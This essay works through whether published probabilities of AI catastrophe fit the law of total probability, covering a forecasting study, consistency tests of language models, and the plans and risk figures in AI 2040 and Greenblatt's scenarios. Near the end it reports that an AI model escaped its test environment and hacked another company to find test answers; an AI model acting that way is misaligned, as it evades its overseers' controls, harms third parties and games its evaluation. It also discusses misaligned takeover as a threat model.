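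The test was also easy to pass. A person who states all four numbers fails the exact test if any of them is slightly wrong. If the person states only three, the fourth is calculated to fit them, which hides the error. Emma says 35% overall and 10% with a slowdown, and gives a slowdown a weight of 30%. She would have passed the institute's audit with an implied estimate of 46% for a future without a slowdown. Her actual estimate is 40%, but the institute would not have asked for it. Even Daniel, whose overall estimate of 50% lies outside the range of his scenario estimates, would have passed if he had given a slowdown any weight up to about 55%.

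The institute itself conceded that a dart-throwing chimp would produce a coherent set sometimes. How often is easy to work out. Suppose the chimp's first two darts give the event a weight of 20% and put the risk with the event at 50%. Futures with the event then contribute 10 points. The remaining 80% of futures can contribute anything from 0 to 80 points, so the overall estimate passes if it lands anywhere between 10% and 90%. The width of that window is 80 points, and it would be the same for any other scenario estimate, because changing the scenario estimate moves both ends equally. In symbols, the overall estimate P(D) passes if

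P(S) × P(D|S) ≤ P(D) ≤ P(S) × P(D|S) + 1 − P(S).

A random overall estimate therefore passes with probability 1 − P(S). If the weight is random too, this averages to one half, so about 323 of 647 randomly filled-in sets would fail. The participants failed far less often.

However, participants didn't choose their overall estimates at random, and the chance of passing by luck depends heavily on the overall estimate. A chimp that started from the concerned group's final median of 20% and drew the other two numbers at random would still pass about half the time. If it started from the sceptics' 0.12%, it would pass less than 1% of the time, because almost any random scenario contributes more than 0.12 percentage points. Sceptics who passed had to scale their scenario estimates down to match their low overall ones, which is some evidence that they understood what they were doing.

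Sceptics often passed more easily, though, by treating the event as irrelevant. Anyone who does so gives the same estimate with the event as overall, so the implied estimate without it is also the same, and the set passes whatever the weight. The notes to the Forecasting Research Institute's published data, *adversarial-collab*, give the example of a sceptic called Eve, who gave serious AI-assisted cyberattacks a weight of 15% and put the risk at 3% both overall and after such attacks. The institute also calculated how much participants expected the answer to each question to improve their forecast of catastrophe. The median sceptic expected no improvement for 17 of the 37 questions, and the median concerned participant expected none for 7. A good part of the 647 sets therefore passed without anyone having to think about how the numbers fitted together.

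The three numbers in a set also have to come from the same time. By the end of the study, 16 of the 22 participants had changed their overall estimate, and the published data contain different overall estimates from the same participant for different cruxes. One concerned participant went from 60% to 30% in eight weeks, partly because public attention to AI risk had grown. If this participant had initially given an event a 60% chance of happening and estimated a 60% risk of catastrophe in that case, the event would contribute 36 percentage points to the overall risk. That is consistent with an overall estimate of 60% but not with one of 30%. Comparing the scenario estimate from April with the overall estimate from June would therefore show a contradiction, even though the participant never held both estimates at once.

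Averaging across people causes a similar problem. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a companion study, reports scenario estimates for a group of experts. Each is the group's average overall estimate, 17%, multiplied by the average factor by which the event would change a person's risk. Such estimates can break the law of total probability even if every member of the group obeys it. For example, Anna and Boris are both coherent and both say 31% overall. On average, they give a slowdown a 50% chance and put the risk at 10% with one and 60% without, which would require an overall estimate of 35%. Boris's 80% for an unslowed race raises the average scenario estimate, even though he thinks such a race is unlikely.

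### Ordinary judgement

The institute's participants were unusually practised, and they had help. People do worse in experiments on ordinary judgement. The best-known error is the *conjunction fallacy*, which is judging it more likely that two things are both true than that one of them is. A forecaster with a negative implied estimate makes the same mistake indirectly. Their weight × risk with the event is the probability that the event and the catastrophe both happen, and it exceeds their probability of the catastrophe.

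Fintan Costello and Paul Watts have argued that many such errors come from random noise in an otherwise sound process. In their model, a person estimates a probability by counting remembered or imagined cases, but misreads some of them. This pulls every estimate towards 50%, because a rare event has more cases that can be wrongly counted as a yes than as a no. If the person misreads 5% of cases, the average estimate is 0.9 times the true share plus 5 percentage points. So if an event occurs in 10% of cases, made up of 4% under one scenario and 6% under another, the person will on average estimate 14% for the whole but 8.6% and 10.4% for the two parts, which add up to 19%.

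If this is right, errors should cancel in some combinations of estimates and accumulate in others. For any two events, the probabilities of each should add up to the probability of at least one plus the probability of both. Each side has two estimates, so the noise cancels on average. Costello and Watts found that people's average judgements came close to satisfying this equation, even though the same people broke other rules. Splitting one event into two parts puts one estimate on one side and two on the other, so the noise doesn't cancel. The effect would be worst for small probabilities. A 5% misreading rate would turn a true share of 0.1% into an estimate of about 5%, so forecasters who report 0.1% must be using a more careful method than this sort of counting.

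People have sometimes cited the *disjunction effect* as evidence that judgement breaks the law of total probability. In a 1992 experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir, participants imagined that they had played a gamble with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and could play again. About two thirds accepted the second gamble if they had won the first, and more than half did if they had lost, but only about a third did if they didn't know the result. If these were one person's probabilities for a single event, they would fail the range test, because a third is lower than both other figures.

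These figures measure how often participants chose an option, however, and nobody in the experiment estimated a probability. The participants violated the sure-thing principle, which says that someone who would choose the same option whichever way an uncertain matter turns out should also choose it before knowing. A person might have a good reason for playing after a win (the money feels free) and another after a loss (a chance to recover), but no clear reason while waiting for the result. This weakness in decision-making could affect what governments do about AI, but it doesn't show that anyone's probability estimates are incoherent.

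### Language models asked one question at a time

Language models provide evidence that the institute's study couldn't. Researchers can put related questions to a model in separate sessions, without showing it the earlier answers or asking it to revise them, and can repeat this thousands of times. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) calls incoherence "the rule rather than the exception", because models answer about each event independently and nothing forces the answers to agree.

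Early language models often gave inconsistent probabilities. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on 51 pairs of future events. They asked for the probability of each event and the probability of each given the other. The probability that both happen can be calculated starting from either event, and the two results should be the same. They differed by more than 4 percentage points in 58.8% of GPT-4's sets, only slightly better than the older GPT-3.5-turbo's 68.6%. GPT-4 improved much more on the simpler task of making the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 100%, with serious failures in 10.9% of cases compared with 52.6% for GPT-3.5-turbo.

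A year later, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* included a test of this rule. It asked models for all four numbers (the overall estimate, how likely a scenario is, and the estimates if the scenario does and doesn't happen), so it could apply the exact test with an allowance for small errors. The allowance was roughly comparable to letting the chances of a Republican and a Democratic president add up to 110%. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the stronger reasoning models of 2024, exceeded it in 45% to 47% of cases by a measure based on guaranteed betting profits, and in 63% to 69% by a statistical measure. Comparing these rates with the institute's 2% is unfair to the model, because it had to supply the fourth number itself and didn't get a second try.

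The best models of 2026 are far more consistent, at least when they are given the relevant evidence. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven models on the law of total probability. In one kind of problem, a model reads several reports about a claim, along with each source's record of past reports. It then estimates how likely the claim is to be true, how likely one of the sources is to be careful or careless, and how likely the claim is to be true in each case. With two possible states, this takes five questions, each asked in a fresh session. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct estimates for the claim differed from the weighted sums of its other answers by 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. On a typical problem, the gap was half a point or less.

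Smaller and less consistent models had gaps several times as large. The worst of the seven, Claude Haiku 5.5, had an average gap equivalent to about 9 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to separate noise from a persistent mismatch. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's varied around zero from one wording to the next, so averaging several answers would remove most of it. More of Gemini's gap remained under every wording. Similarly, if a person like Emma wavers between 31% and 35% from day to day, her mismatch is noise. Her beliefs don't fit together if she says 35% every time.

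These problems are easier than forecasting AI catastrophe in two ways. First, Potash used only problems whose main probabilities lay between 10% and 90%, so the models never had to handle a probability as small as Kim's 0.02%. Second, some of the problems stated every number, while a forecaster estimating the chance of AI catastrophe given a slowdown is given none. The models were almost perfectly consistent when every number was stated, but much less consistent when they had to interpret words such as "usually" and combine several uncertain claims. On the hardest problems of that kind, Haiku's average gap was more than twice its overall average.

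Forecasts of real events are a harder test. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, gave 15 models the recent daily returns of a stock and asked in separate sessions how likely the next day's return was to fall into various ranges. They calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. In one case, a model gave 40% and 38.33% for two neighbouring ranges but 81.67% for the two combined, which is 3.34 points more than their sum. A bettor who put a third of a dollar on each of the three bets would be sure to gain 1.1 cents.

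The most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, lost 0.2 cents per dollar on average, and the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, lost almost 20 cents. The losses grew when Andrews and Sarkar added questions that linked two stocks or several days, because each extra link is another opportunity for a contradiction. Telling a model how often past returns had fallen into each range made its answers more coherent, but adding a news headline about the company made them less so. Details unrelated to the stock could increase the losses tenfold. Whatever people have read most recently about AI may affect them in a similar way, though Andrews and Sarkar didn't test that.

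Even without conditional questions, a model can give the scenarios weights that don't add up to 100%. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that Jev, a model that outputs probabilities directly, gave a total of about 114% to three possibilities, exactly one of which had to be true. Totals are further off when the numbers come from different forecasters. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) collected probabilities for the possible outcomes of real events, taking each outcome's figure from a different model. For the party that would win the 2026 election for governor of New York, the figures were 83%, 26% and 24%, a total of about 134%. For the number of international health emergencies that the World Health Organization would declare in 2026, they added up to only 71%. In both cases, each model could have been consistent with itself. The same problem arises when someone combines one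 expert's odds of a slowdown with another's estimate of the risk if there is a slowdown.

### Are coherent forecasters more accurate?

If coherent forecasters were also more accurate, the check would help readers judge whose estimates of AI catastrophe to believe, decades before anyone could score them. There is some evidence that they are. Christopher Karvetski and colleagues found in 2013 that a group's average forecast became more accurate when they corrected each person's incoherent answers and gave more weight to people whose original answers were more coherent. Among the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested, the ranking by coherence almost matched the ranking by accuracy, with a correlation of 0.91 (1 would be a perfect match). However, the models differed little in accuracy. Their average Brier scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, while their guaranteed losses varied by a factor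 of about a hundred.

Potash also found that, within each model, the larger the gap between the direct answer and the weighted sum, the further the direct answer tended to be from the correct one, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. This is partly because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. But the gap doesn't show which answer to distrust. When the two disagreed, Gemini's direct answers were usually worse, while for Haiku and DeepSeek V4-Pro the weighted sums were. So there is no general reason to prefer an overall estimate built up from scenarios to one given directly.

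The evidence that following the law of total probability predicts accuracy is weaker than the evidence for coherence in general. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* compared ten rules as predictors of accuracy. The rule that the probability of two events both happening equals the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first predicted accuracy very well, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.92 across two sets of questions and two measures. For the law of total probability, the correlations were 0.20 and 0.77 on questions from forecasting sites and −0.11 and 0.06 on questions generated from news articles.

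Part of the reason may be that a lazy forecaster can satisfy the law by giving the same answer every time. Someone who answers 50% to every question passes, but fails the rule about two events together, which requires an answer of 25%. Repeating an overall estimate for every scenario, as Eve did for cyberattacks, is a more sophisticated version of the same shortcut. A forecaster might do this after carefully judging that the scenario doesn't matter, or without thinking about it, and the estimates would look the same.

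Forcing a forecaster to be coherent doesn't seem to help much either. In the same study, researchers built a version of GPT-4o-mini that compared its answers to related questions and adjusted them to agree better. It became more consistent on the rules the researchers chose, with the smallest improvement on the law of total probability, but it didn't reliably become more accurate or more consistent on other rules. Fluri and colleagues had earlier found a similar problem with GPT-4. When they instructed it to think about each question together with its negation, serious failures on negation fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but failures on the test with pairs of events rose from 58.8% to 68.6%. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* points out that moving two contradictory answers towards each other can make the better one less accurate.

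Training for accuracy also produces some coherence. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to forecast real events and ran the ten consistency tests on it. Violations fell by 15% on the betting measure and 4% on the statistical one, although the model got worse on the negation test. This suggests that coherence and accuracy go together mainly because better forecasters tend to have both, so a person can't expect to become more accurate just by making their estimates add up.

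When forecasters disagree widely, checking their estimates for coherence does little to show who is right. The institute's sceptical and concerned participants together passed the audit in 98% of cases, yet the two groups' median estimates differed by a factor of about 170. At least one group is therefore badly wrong about the risk, even though its members' estimates almost always fit together.

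## Do published odds for whole sets of AI scenarios add up?

Each of the Forecasting Research Institute's questions covered two scenarios, one in which an event happens and one in which it doesn't. Some authors have published longer lists of scenarios, with the odds of each and the risk of catastrophe in each. If one person gives all these figures and an overall estimate, anyone can run the exact test of whether they agree.

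One such list accompanies *AI 2040*, which six authors released in July 2026 through the AI Futures Project, a US nonprofit. *AI 2040* is a story about how the United States and China might agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, and the authors call it "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". They compare this course, Plan A, with several others. In a supplement, one of the six, Eli Lifland, estimates the risk of misaligned takeover under most of the plans, and he and four co-authors estimate how likely each plan is. In a misaligned takeover, AI systems seize control and pursue goals that their makers didn't intend. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports the figures.

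### The plans in AI 2040

In Plan A, the major powers agree on a slowdown that inspectors can verify, and companies make almost all AI research public. In Axios' *First look* (2026), the project's leader, Thomas Larsen, describes spreading development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". In Plan B, the United States sabotages China's AI programme and uses the lead it gains to work on safety. In Plan C+, domestic regulation, along with measures such as export controls, slows American companies by at least two months. Plan C has no such regulation, but the leading company gives up at least a month of its lead to work on safety. In Plan D, companies race at almost full speed and devote at least 1% of their resources to safety.

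Lifland expects these choices to make a large difference to the time available. Under Plan A, he expects about six years to pass between the first AI that can fully take over coding and the first that could take over the world, compared with about one year under Plan D. He also expects a million researcher-years of safety work under Plan A and 200 under Plan D.

His table gives the chance of *avoiding* takeover, so the risk is 100% minus his figure:

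| | Chance of avoiding takeover | Risk of takeover | Odds of the plan, range across five authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | 72% | 28% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage of China | 50% | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | 45% | 55% | 8–25% |
| C: burning the lead | 40% | 60% | 10–20% |
| D: race | 25% | 75% | 25–50% |

The remaining probability belongs to "other", which includes Plan S. In Plan S, governments halt frontier development for at least a few years, and the authors think this might be even better than Plan A. They also mention a Plan E, a race in which less than 1% of resources go to safety. It would be worse than Plan D and presumably also belongs to "other". Lifland's table has no risk for "other", and the risk could be low or high because the category includes such different plans.

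### Adding up the figures

The simplest way to get one set of weights from the ranges is to take the middle of each. The midpoints add up to 89.5%, which leaves 10.5% for "other":

| | Weight (midpoint) | Risk | Weight × risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 9% | 28% | 2.5% |
| Plan B | 11.5% | 50% | 5.8% |
| Plan C+ | 16.5% | 55% | 9.1% |
| Plan C | 15% | 60% | 9.0% |
| Plan D | 37.5% | 75% | 28.1% |
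| Other | 10.5% | 0–100% | 0–10.5% |
| Total | 100% | | 54–65% |

The named plans contribute about 54 percentage points of risk, more than half of it from Plan D. The overall estimate would therefore range from about 54%, if "other" were perfectly safe, to about 65%, if it always ended in takeover.

Nobody has to believe that result, though, because the midpoints aren't any one author's odds. Plan D's midpoint, 37.5%, is a particularly poor summary. Larsen thinks a race is 50% likely, but the other four say 30% (Daniel Kokotajlo and Romeo Dean), 28% (Ryan Greenblatt) and 25% (Lifland).

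We can therefore get closer to Lifland's own view by using his 25% for Plan D and keeping the midpoints for the rest. The named plans then contribute 45 percentage points and "other" rises to 23%, so the overall estimate is between 45% and 68%. If "other" is at least as dangerous as Plan A and at most as dangerous as Plan D, the range narrows to about 52% to 62%.

The only limits that don't depend on guessing his odds come from the ranges themselves. Lifland is one of the five authors, so each of his odds must lie within the range for that plan. To find the lowest possible overall estimate, we put every named plan at the bottom of its range and make "other" perfectly safe:

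0.03 × 28 + 0.08 × 50 + 0.08 × 55 + 0.10 × 60 + 0.25 × 75 = 34%.

These weights add up to 54%, which leaves 46% for "other". If all of the "other" futures ended in takeover, the total would be 34 + 46 = 80%. This is the highest possible total, because every named plan has a risk below 100%, so moving weight from "other" to a named plan would lower it.

Knowing Lifland's exact odds for Plan D doesn't narrow this interval, because both extremes already put Plan D at 25%, which is the bottom of the range and also his own figure. Almost all the uncertainty comes from "other". If we knew that he gave "other" 10%, rather than anything up to 46%, its unknown risk could move the total by at most 10 points.

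Hamamoto reports no overall estimate from Lifland to compare with these sums. If the figures in the table were exactly the scenario estimates that the law requires, an overall estimate of takeover below 34% or above 80% would contradict them, whatever Lifland thought about "other". Any estimate within that range could be consistent with them.

### One person's risks and another person's odds

The midpoint calculation combines Lifland's risks with odds from five people. This would be harmless if the five agreed about the risks, but they don't. For Plan D, three authors' odds and risks are available:

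| | Odds of Plan D | Risk under Plan D | Contribution to overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 28% | 45% | 12.6 points |
| Lifland | 25% | 75% | 18.8 points |
| Kokotajlo | 30% | 90% | 27.0 points |

Their odds are nearly the same, so almost all of the difference comes from how dangerous they think a race would be. (The risks for Greenblatt and Kokotajlo come from a separate comparison of the authors' views with looser assumptions, so small differences from Lifland's figure mean little.)

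Someone who combined Larsen's 50% odds of Plan D with Kokotajlo's 90% risk would get 45 percentage points of risk from Plan D alone. But if Larsen agreed with Greenblatt about the danger, Plan D could add as little as 22.5 points to his own overall estimate. Averaging different people's figures wouldn't solve the problem, as the example of Anna and Boris showed.

The authors disagree even more about Plan C. Larsen and Kokotajlo put the risk of takeover at roughly 70%, Lifland and Dean at about 50%, Brendan Halstead at about a third, and Greenblatt at about 20%.

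Lifland's 50% is odd, because his table implies 60% for Plan C. The story version of Plan C doesn't distinguish it from C+, but 50% can't be his estimate for the two combined if the table's figures are exact. His risks are 55% for C+ and 60% for C, so by the range test, any average of the two must be at least 55%.

The mismatch probably isn't serious. "About 50/50" is a rounded figure for one story about Plan C, while the 60% covers many ways the plan might go. Replacing 60% with 50% would also lower the overall estimate by only 1.5 points, because Plan C has a weight of 15%.

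### Medians and means

Another problem is that the figures in Lifland's table are medians, and this would remain a problem even if he published all his own odds. For each plan, he considered various ways of carrying it out and reported the middle value, but the law of total probability requires the mean.

This follows from applying the law within a single plan. The different ways a race could go don't overlap, and together they cover every future with a race. The risk under Plan D is therefore the mean of the risks for each way, weighted by how likely that way is given a race.

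The median can be quite different. Suppose each plan has three equally likely versions. The risks below are invented, except that the middle ones match Lifland's medians:

| | Careful version | Typical version | Careless version | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 12% | 28% | 65% | 28% | 35% |
| Plan D | 30% | 75% | 90% | 75% | 65% |

For Plan A, the careless version raises the mean because it is much worse than the typical one. For Plan D, the mean is lower than the median because the typical version is already so dangerous that a careless one can't be much worse, while a careful one could be much better. This pattern depends on what Lifland thinks about the unusual versions, though it is natural to expect it in general because a low risk has more room to rise and a high one has more room to fall.

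In the midpoint calculation, using 35% for Plan A adds 0.6 points and using 65% for Plan D removes 3.8. Together, these corrections lower the named plans' contribution from 54 points to about 51. We therefore could not judge from a three-point gap between Lifland's overall estimate and the sum of his medians whether he was coherent.

Given its median, Plan A's mean could be anywhere from 14% to 64%, and Plan D's anywhere from 37.5% to 87.5%. At least half the probability must lie at or above the median, so the mean is lowest when half sits exactly at the median and half at zero, which makes the mean half the median. At least half must also lie at or below the median, so the mean is highest when half sits at the median and half at 100%, which puts the mean midway between the median and 100%.

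If we apply these limits to every plan, the interval of 34% to 80% widens to 17% to 90%. Only an overall estimate outside the wider interval would prove that Lifland's figures were inconsistent. The extremes are hardly believable, since they would require, for example, that half of all versions of a full-speed race carry no risk. But an overall estimate of 30% would be a reason to ask Lifland how he sees the unusual versions, not to accuse him of inconsistency.

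Given the same limits, medians alone can't establish which plan is safer. Plan A's mean risk could in principle be 64% and Plan D's 37.5%, though this would take a very strange set of beliefs. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise estimates but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. A reader can reasonably accept the ranking as his considered view without trusting the sum to the nearest ten points.

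### A plan that someone attempts and a plan that happens

The two columns also describe slightly different events. Lifland estimated the risks assuming that somebody attempts the plan from early 2029, while the odds are for the plan actually happening. The difference matters most for Plan A, because an international deal can fail after it starts. One of the authors estimates a roughly 35% to 40% chance that such a deal dissolves or loses most of its effect within five years.

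Suppose there is an 18% chance that governments attempt Plan A, and half of these attempts collapse. The risk is 10% if the deal lasts and 46% if it collapses, so it averages 28% over all attempts, as in Lifland's table. Now suppose the authors' odds of 9% for Plan A include only deals that last, while they count collapsed deals as races under Plan D. The calculation would then make two mistakes:

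| | Weight | Risk used | Correct risk | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal lasts | 9% | 28% | 10% | 1.6 points |
| Deal collapses | 9% | 75% | 46% | 2.6 points |

The overall estimate would be about four points too high, even though every figure was reasonable under its own definition. This problem disappears if the authors instead count every attempted deal under Plan A. Using the same description of each scenario for both its odds and its risk avoids the error.

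The description also includes a starting date. In September 2026, Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee that he saw about a 50% chance that AI would automate the whole process of AI research by the end of 2028. In those futures, a plan that began in early 2029 would start after the authors expect progress to accelerate sharply, so the risks in the table may be too low. If "Plan D happens" includes races that start in 2028, Lifland's 75% applies to only some of the futures in that row.

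He might also have imagined somebody imposing each plan from outside. His figures would then be interventional estimates, but the law of total probability requires ordinary scenario estimates.

Finally, the odds date from July and can change. Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia* lists an interview in which Kokotajlo discusses why he had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt Plan A. Lifland's risks for Plan D and Plan A differ by 47 points, so moving 10 points of weight from Plan D to Plan A lowers the overall estimate by 4.7 points. An author's overall estimate in December could therefore differ by several points from one based on the July odds without any inconsistency.

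### A second total from the same plans

The AI Futures Project also fears that if companies do align superintelligent AI, a tiny group of people, or even one person, could use it to take over the world. Because avoiding AI takeover isn't enough for a good outcome, Lifland gives a separate probability of a "great future" under each plan: 42% for Plan A, 25% each for B and C+, 20% for C and 10% for D.

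We can add these up with the same midpoint weights:

| | Weight | Takeover | No takeover, but no great future | Great future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 9% | 2.5% | 2.7% | 3.8% |
| Plan B | 11.5% | 5.8% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Plan C+ | 16.5% | 9.1% | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| Plan C | 15% | 9.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Plan D | 37.5% | 28.1% | 5.6% | 3.8% |
| Named plans | 89.5% | 54.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% |

"Other" can add up to 10.5 points to any of the last three columns. The chance of a great future is therefore between about 18% and 28%, and the chance of not getting one is between about 72% and 82%. Someone who held all these views could truthfully report a p(doom) of 60% if "doom" meant takeover and 77% if it meant any future that isn't great.

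The races and the slowdown (Plan A) each contribute 3.8 percentage points to the overall chance of a great future. Lifland thinks a great future is over four times as likely under Plan A as in a race, but that a race is about four times as likely to happen.

The 42% applies only if somebody attempts Plan A. The 3.8% in the table is the probability that Plan A happens *and* leads to a great future. Hamamoto's article originally presented 42% as the team's estimate of the plan's chance of success, then corrected this three months later.

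### Greenblatt's five levels of political will

Greenblatt had published a set of scenarios of his own nine months before *AI 2040*. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, distinguishes five plans by how much political will exists to reduce the danger, and so by how much time there is for safety work:

| | Political will | Time or effort for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years, with slow and controlled progress |
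| Plan B | The US government acts | 1 to 3 years of lead time |
| Plan C | The leading AI company acts | A lead of 2 to 9 months |
| Plan D | A small team inside a company acts | A limited share of computing power |
| Plan E | Almost nobody acts | Almost none |

In Plans C and D, people working on safety aim to hand the work over to AI systems they have some reason to trust. Under Plan E, Greenblatt thinks the main task is to create more political will, since hardly anyone is available to carry out a technical plan.

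He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. If the five plans cover every future in which companies build dangerously capable AI, and the other three risks lie between these two, his overall estimate for those futures must be between 7% and 75%. That range is so wide that it is a weak test of whether his estimates are consistent. The risk under Plan E is more than ten times the risk under Plan A, so his overall estimate depends heavily on how he expects governments and companies to behave.

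In 2026 he put the risk at about 20% under *AI 2040*'s Plan C and 45% under its Plan D, which resemble his own plans of the same names. As a rough illustration, we can apply those risks to his 2025 list and give Plans C and D made-up weights of 40% each. The two plans would then contribute 8 + 18 = 26 percentage points to his overall estimate. The other 20% of futures would add 1.4 points if they all belonged to Plan A and 15 points if they all belonged to Plan E, so his overall estimate would have to be between about 27% and 41%.

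The same arithmetic helps explain why Greenblatt thinks people should concentrate on improving Plans C and D. With a weight of 10%, Plan A would contribute only 0.7 points of risk, so making it perfectly safe would lower the overall risk by only that much. Halving the risk under Plan D would lower it by nine points. Work on getting a better plan adopted can still be worthwhile if it has a realistic chance of success, because moving ten points of weight from Plan D to Plan A would lower the overall risk by 3.8 points.

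### Plans with the same letter

Greenblatt's 2026 risk estimates may not apply to his 2025 plans, because the same letter doesn't always refer to the same plan. In his Plan B, the US government secures a lead, while *AI 2040*'s Plan B requires sabotage. The risk estimates for Plan A also differ greatly. Hamamoto reports that *AI 2040*'s authors individually put the chance of avoiding takeover under Plan A at 70% to 81%, which implies a risk of 19% to 30%. If Greenblatt is among them, his risk estimate for "Plan A" rose from 7% to at least 19% in nine months.

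He may have become more pessimistic, but the estimates could also differ because they cover different scenarios. His 2025 plan describes a world with strong cooperation and ten years for safety work, while the 2026 figures cover attempts at a slowdown, including weak ones and ones that collapse. Combining the 7% with the 2026 odds would probably underestimate the risk, even though both came from the same person.

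In *Against SURA* (October 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2040*, merges the project's plans into two groups, giving the letters A and C yet another meaning. His "Plan A" combines A, S and "other", and means working for a global pause. His "Plan C" combines B, C+, C and "sort of D", and is for a world where nobody achieves a pause and the race continues.

With Lifland's risks and the midpoint odds, Alexander's merged Plan C has a risk of about 65% and a weight of 80.5% if it includes all of Plan D. If it includes none of Plan D, the risk is about 55% and the weight is 43%.

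"Sort of D" leaves it unclear how much of the race belongs there. If Alexander's Plan C includes only races in which some company makes a serious effort at safety, the other races need their own group. Otherwise his two groups don't cover every future, and an estimate for each wouldn't be enough to calculate an overall one. At the midpoint odds, leaving out all of Plan D would omit 37.5% of futures and 28 percentage points of risk.

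## What can be checked when some scenarios or their odds are missing?

Lifland estimated the risk under every plan he named. Most people who talk about AI catastrophe give only an overall estimate and perhaps one or two scenario estimates. The missing figures still have to be consistent with the stated ones, so a reader can often calculate what a missing figure must be and then ask whether the person seems to believe it.

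### Kokotajlo's 70% and 15%

Daniel Kokotajlo, the executive director of the AI Futures Project, put his overall estimate at 70% in an episode of the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* released on 13 July 2026. Hamamoto (2026) explains in *Don't misread what the 70% means* that the figure is his probability of a very large catastrophe in which AI systems take control, and that extinction is only one form it could take.

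Two weeks later Kokotajlo gave a scenario estimate, in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If governments carry out Plan A, the verified slowdown, he sees "something like 15% chance of total catastrophe", though he said that different people have different answers. He also said that the authors' odds of Plan A "or something like it" run from 5% to 20%. (Their published table has 3% to 15%, perhaps because it leaves out similar plans.)

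These are the three numbers the Forecasting Research Institute asked for, so its formula gives the implied estimate for all the worlds without Plan A:

| Weight of Plan A | Risk from Plan A | Risk left for the other worlds | Implied estimate for the other worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.75 points | 69.25 points | 73% |
| 10% | 1.5 points | 68.5 points | 76% |
| 15% | 2.25 points | 67.75 points | 80% |
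| 20% | 3 points | 67 points | 84% |

The figures are coherent in every row. They would stop being coherent only if Plan A had a weight above about 35%.

Kokotajlo's own odds of Plan A were 15% in July, so his implied estimate is 80%. That estimate depends very little on the 15% risk he gives for Plan A. If that risk were 30%, the top of the range *AI 2040* gives for takeover, the implied estimate would fall to 77%. If Plan A were perfectly safe, it would rise to 82%. His overall estimate of 70% matters much more, since lowering it by one point would lower the implied estimate by about 1.2 points.

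This is reassuring because "total catastrophe" may not mean the same thing as AI taking control. Kokotajlo was discussing concentration of power when he gave the 15% figure. In one of his team's tabletop games, the AIs were aligned, but the US president became a dictator and divided the world with China's leader. If "total catastrophe" includes endings like that, the risk of AI takeover under Plan A is below 15%, but the implied estimate still can't exceed 82%.

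### Does he seem to believe the 80%?

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that AIs turning on us is "more likely than not under current conditions". A week later, on Lawfare's podcast, he said that people building superintelligence in a race would "most likely" lose control of it. Both remarks fit an estimate of 80%, but also one of 55%. They also describe the present course, while the worlds without Plan A include some in which governments shut down AI development.

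His estimates for other plans allow a more precise check. In July he gave a full-speed race (Plan D) odds of 30% and a risk of 90%, which contributes 27 percentage points to his overall estimate. Plan A contributes 2.25. The remaining 55% of futures would have to contribute the other 40.75 points, so their average risk would have to be 74%.

That is slightly high for him, because those futures include Plan C, where he puts the risk at roughly 70%, and the presumably safer shutdown (Plan S). If all of them were as dangerous as Plan C, his overall estimate would be 68%. If the shutdown accounted for 5 of the 55 percentage points and had a risk of 15%, it would be 65%. He could easily have rounded either figure up to 70% in an interview, so his estimates look consistent.

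His answers about alignment fit together in the same way. When asked whether people will solve it given enough time, he said "Yes, probably", provided they do Plan A really well. All things considered, he thought they won't solve it in time. The two answers are compatible because he doesn't expect Plan A to happen.

### How new odds should change the overall estimate

If Kokotajlo keeps his 15% for Plan A and the implied 80% for everything else, each percentage point of weight that moves to Plan A lowers his overall estimate by about 0.65 points.

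Kokotajlo's odds changed within weeks. In July, an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, looking for the test answers. By 3 August, according to the host of Lawfare's podcast, Kokotajlo had raised his odds of Plan A from 15% to 18% and cut his odds of Plan D from 30% to 20%.

Three more points for Plan A would lower the overall estimate by about two points. But Plan D lost ten points, and the seven that didn't go to Plan A must have gone to the remaining worlds. At the 74% average for those worlds, the total change is

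−10 × 0.90 + 3 × 0.15 + 7 × 0.74 = −3.4 points,

which would bring him from 70% to about 67%.

If he still said 70% in August, he was not necessarily inconsistent. The calculation assumes that the incident changed only his view of politics, but an AI system breaking out of a test is also evidence about how hard such systems are to control. If the incident raised his estimates for the worlds without Plan A by about four points each, the two effects would cancel.

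By late November he had become more worried about timing. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he said it was slightly more likely than not that companies would fully automate AI research in 2027. The deal in *AI 2040* begins in 2029. If he concluded that the deal would probably come too late and cut its odds to 5%, his overall estimate should rise to about 76%, again keeping his other estimates the same.

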